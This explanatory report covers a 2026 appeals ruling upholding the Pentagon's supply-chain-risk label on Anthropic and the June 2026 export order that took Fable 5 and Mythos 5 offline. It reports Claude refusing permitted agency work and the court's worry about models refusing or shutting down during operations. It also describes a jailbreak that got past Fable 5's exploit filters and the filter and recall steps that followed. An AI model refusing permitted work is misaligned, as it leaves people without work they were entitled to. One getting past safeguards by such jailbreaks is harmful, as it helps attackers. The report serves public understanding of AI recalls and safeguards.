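The appeals court in Washington upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one, four days before the Pentagon's deadline. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

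The case depended on the meaning of a few words in Section 4713, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts, so "manipulate" must also mean a hostile act.

The majority disagreed. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Neither definition requires a bad motive. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic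 does it", according to the Associated Press story *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, published by myMotherLode.

On this reading, the way a company trains a model can be the risk. Anthropic acknowledged building restrictions into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and allowed under its contract. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

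By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government use, after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained that the judges did not think this mattered, because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. But on a closed network, someone with access would presumably have to install an update before it took effect, so the department would have had some control over that risk.

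Steptoe described two other pieces of evidence that the court relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic had told the department that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The refusals are weak evidence about military systems, particularly since Anthropic later resolved the problem, but Anthropic's objection shows that it and the department disagreed over what the contract allowed. The court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and gave him extra deference on national security, so it did not need strong proof.

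The judges also rejected Anthropic's complaint that it had no chance to reply before the designation. They accepted that the department had to act urgently, since the Iran war began within days of the dispute, and noted that Anthropic had responded afterward without changing Hegseth's mind. Anthropic had pointed out that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which suggested that the matter was not urgent. The majority answered that the department's continued work with the company was limited.

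Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that section 3252 requires a bad motive, since the two laws use different words. But they disagreed with her finding that Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court saw no causal connection between that criticism and the designation, and concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

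### The dissent

When the court heard the case in May, Henderson called the department's action "spectacular overreach", according to *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026). In her later dissent, she used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the history of the act, but reached the opposite result. She concluded that Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", a description that does not fit a contractor that openly enforces the restrictions in its contract.

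She also warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits on its product that the department considers unreasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gave the example of a cloud company that says it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The majority's definition seems broad enough to cover that company, although the department would still have to show that its decision was reasonable.

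The ruling makes it easier for officials to exclude an unsafe model, because they would not have to prove that anyone sabotaged it. It is less clear that they could exclude a model with an unintended fault. Anthropic chose its restrictions deliberately, but a court might hesitate to say that a company "manipulates" a product by making a training mistake. Section 4713 also covers only purchasing. Hegseth could use it to keep Claude out of defense contracts, but he had to rely on his ordinary authority over his department's networks to remove the copies already on them.

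The majority's reasoning could also discourage developers from keeping the ability to restrict, update or shut down a model after delivery. That ability lets a developer correct a fault or carry out a recall, but after this ruling it could help an agency justify excluding the developer.

Lin's final order still protected Anthropic's work with civilian agencies after the ruling, so the company was an approved supplier to most of them even though the Pentagon excluded it.

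### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company also argued again that Hegseth had bypassed the required notice and retaliated against it for its speech.

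Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, Foretek reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). The government opposed it on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026).

Courts rarely grant such requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought this one had a better chance than most because of the dissent, the conflict with Lin's ruling and the importance of the issue. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. As of November 20, the full court was not known to have decided, and the designation remained in force.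 On CNBC that day, Michael cited the September ruling when he called Anthropic's products "definitely supply chain risks".

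## Two Anthropic models switched off by their maker, June 2026

On June 12, 2026, while the lawsuits over Claude continued, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop supplying two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreigners. Within hours, the company had switched both models off for all customers worldwide. This order restricted the supplier, as the 2024 sales ban on Kaspersky had, whereas the removal orders had told users to get rid of a product.

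### The jailbreak

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organizations that use it to defend their own and other software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had automatic filters to block requests that might help an attacker.

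Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call about something else with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the fault or withdraw the models.

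The two sides describe that demand differently. A source close to Anthropic said officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei refused and that the administration then acted reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). In both accounts, Anthropic withdrew the models only after the government issued a binding order.

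Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. It later tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but most of those models were publicly available, so other researchers could check it. Officials maintained that the jailbreak gave users dangerous abilities, but they published no evidence.

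### What the order said

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei. It required Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving it to any "foreign person", and it threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, though not US citizens or permanent residents.

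News reports disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason. Freifeld, who saw the letter, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. News Times, carrying a Bloomberg story, said he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right. Lutnick named the kind of risk the regulation requires but, as Anthropic complained, gave no details of what had caused the concern. He did not explain how the jailbreak made the models more useful to a foreign military.

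Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department quickly and confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a license for certain exports. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to.

The order's legal basis was much less certain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had said in three published opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer does not receive the technology itself. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it.

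Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, not its weights. The government's best reply would be that a foreign laboratory could distill the model from those answers, so access might amount to handing over the technology. But Commerce does not treat ordinary compiled programs this way, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from them.

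Export control was also a poor match for the danger. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak as a foreign spy, and the order did not bar Americans from using either model.

### Why every customer lost access

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It knew which account had sent a request, but not who was typing. It could, however, cut off a particular customer, and had done so quickly a few weeks earlier when the government objected to a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos.

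Anthropic therefore complied by shutting the models off for everyone, which went further than the order required. If the company had already verified its users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 and could still have jailbroken it. Officials who want to withdraw a dangerous model from everyone would need to order that explicitly.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. The shut-off times in the table come from the companies' public status notices. They show when each company announced the shut-off, which may have been slightly before or after it happened.

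| Date and time (Eastern) | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter | |
| June 12, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces that it has suspended both models | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| June 12, 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 hours 5 minutes |
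| June 12, 11:04 p.m. | Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 hours 43 minutes |
| June 26 | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for approved organizations | 14 days |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | 18 days |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Less than 19 days |

The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 was unavailable for about half a day longer. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that it returned shortly after noon on July 1. The "two-week" figure in the title is correct only for the organizations that got Mythos 5 back on June 26.

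### What happened to products built on Fable 5

IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's suspension notice, which listed the Claude website and the programming interface. To suspend access, Anthropic only had to make its own servers refuse requests for the two models. Anthropic is not known to have said whether requests already in progress could finish.

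Anthropic's other models kept working, including Opus 4.8, an older and less capable one. The effect on a product built on Fable 5 depended on how its maker had prepared:

- Notion switched customers' custom agents, which carry out tasks automatically, from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). Customers could no longer choose Fable 5 for their personal agents.
- At Netlify, a company that hosts websites and passes requests on to AI models, requests to Fable 5 simply failed. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) shows that it posted a notice about this at 4:25 a.m. on June 13, about 11 hours after the letter.

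Switching automatically to another model keeps work going, but users may not notice the recall, as they would if their requests failed and work stopped. Netlify's errors suggest that Anthropic did not redirect all requests to an older model, although it later built that feature into Fable 5 for requests its filters block.

These failures are also better evidence than most of the earlier orders produced, because anyone with an account could send Fable 5 a request and see whether it answered. The public did not have to rely on Anthropic's word. But the test covered only the routes customers could reach, not copies inside a private network.

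### Cloud companies and government users

Amazon's cloud customers may not have lost access at the same time as Anthropic's own. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces Amazon's notice, issued 36 minutes after Anthropic's, in which Amazon said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Anthropic thus relied on Amazon to cut off Amazon's customers. Herrera and Nolan report that both models were offline by 10 p.m.

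Google's and Microsoft's cloud services also offered Fable 5, but it is not known when they cut access. Anthropic reopened its own services first and promised to re-enable the three cloud companies' access "as quickly as possible". All three got the model back later.

Some government users may have kept access longer than the public. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) attributes the National Security Agency's loss of the model to the export controls rather than the supply chain dispute. One source said some analysts learned on a Friday, apparently June 19, a week after the public shut-off, that they would lose Mythos. The agency may have had a separate connection that stayed open, or its managers may have been slow to tell staff that access had already ended. A second source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions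 under previous arrangements.

No copy of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is publicly known to have run on a closed network. That is unsurprising, since the models were three days old and security approval for classified networks is slow. An earlier version of Mythos may have run on one. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An official later said this was an authorized security test. Warner was speaking on June 11, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, so the testers had probably used the version from April.

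The same official reportedly said the agency's testers lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. If they had an installed copy, losing that authority would not have disabled it.

The shut-off also affected people whose job was to examine the models. TechSpot reported that Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand lost access without warning, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was in the middle of an evaluation. Anthropic's foreign employees could not legally use Mythos 5 until June 26 or Fable 5 until June 30, though some may have been needed to fix the fault. In a safety recall, officials would want to exempt the investigators.

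### What customers said it cost

The most detailed public complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for litigation lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the US government on June 23. Legion said it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion is not known to have published a figure for its losses.

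Legion probably overstated the damage. It claimed in its complaint that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026), but the model had been available for only three days. Legion also planned to ask a judge to suspend the order, which would normally require it to show harm that money could not repair. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no judge is known to have ruled on the order by then.

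Security specialists objected for a different reason. Many of them defend networks, and they had lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. By June 14, more than 80 had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, Freifeld reported.

Fable 5 was available so briefly that the effects of withdrawing it are a poor guide to a later recall. Few customers had time to build anything important on it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model after a year of use would disrupt far more work, as the Pentagon found with Claude.

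### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington within days, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26, Lutnick made the first concession by dropping the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government could approve each organization that used it.

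Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 to recognize the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the filter blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old safeguards did. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

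Press accounts had said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic said this was probably impossible for any model, and the government eventually accepted a lower standard.

Anthropic described no change to the underlying model. It could make the repair within 18 days partly because it only had to add a filter around the model. If a model gave dangerous advice or pursued harmful goals on its own, a filter might not catch every case, and the maker might have to retrain and retest the model.

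Anthropic was already keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a precaution that would help in any recall. When the model returned, the company could still have examined everything users had done with it in the three days before the shut-off.

Lutnick's letter of June 30 lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases future ones (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The Commerce Department can restore the license requirement if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

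Anthropic began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's proposal rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. The company promised to start "preliminary mitigations" immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but it did not say at what score it would withdraw a model.
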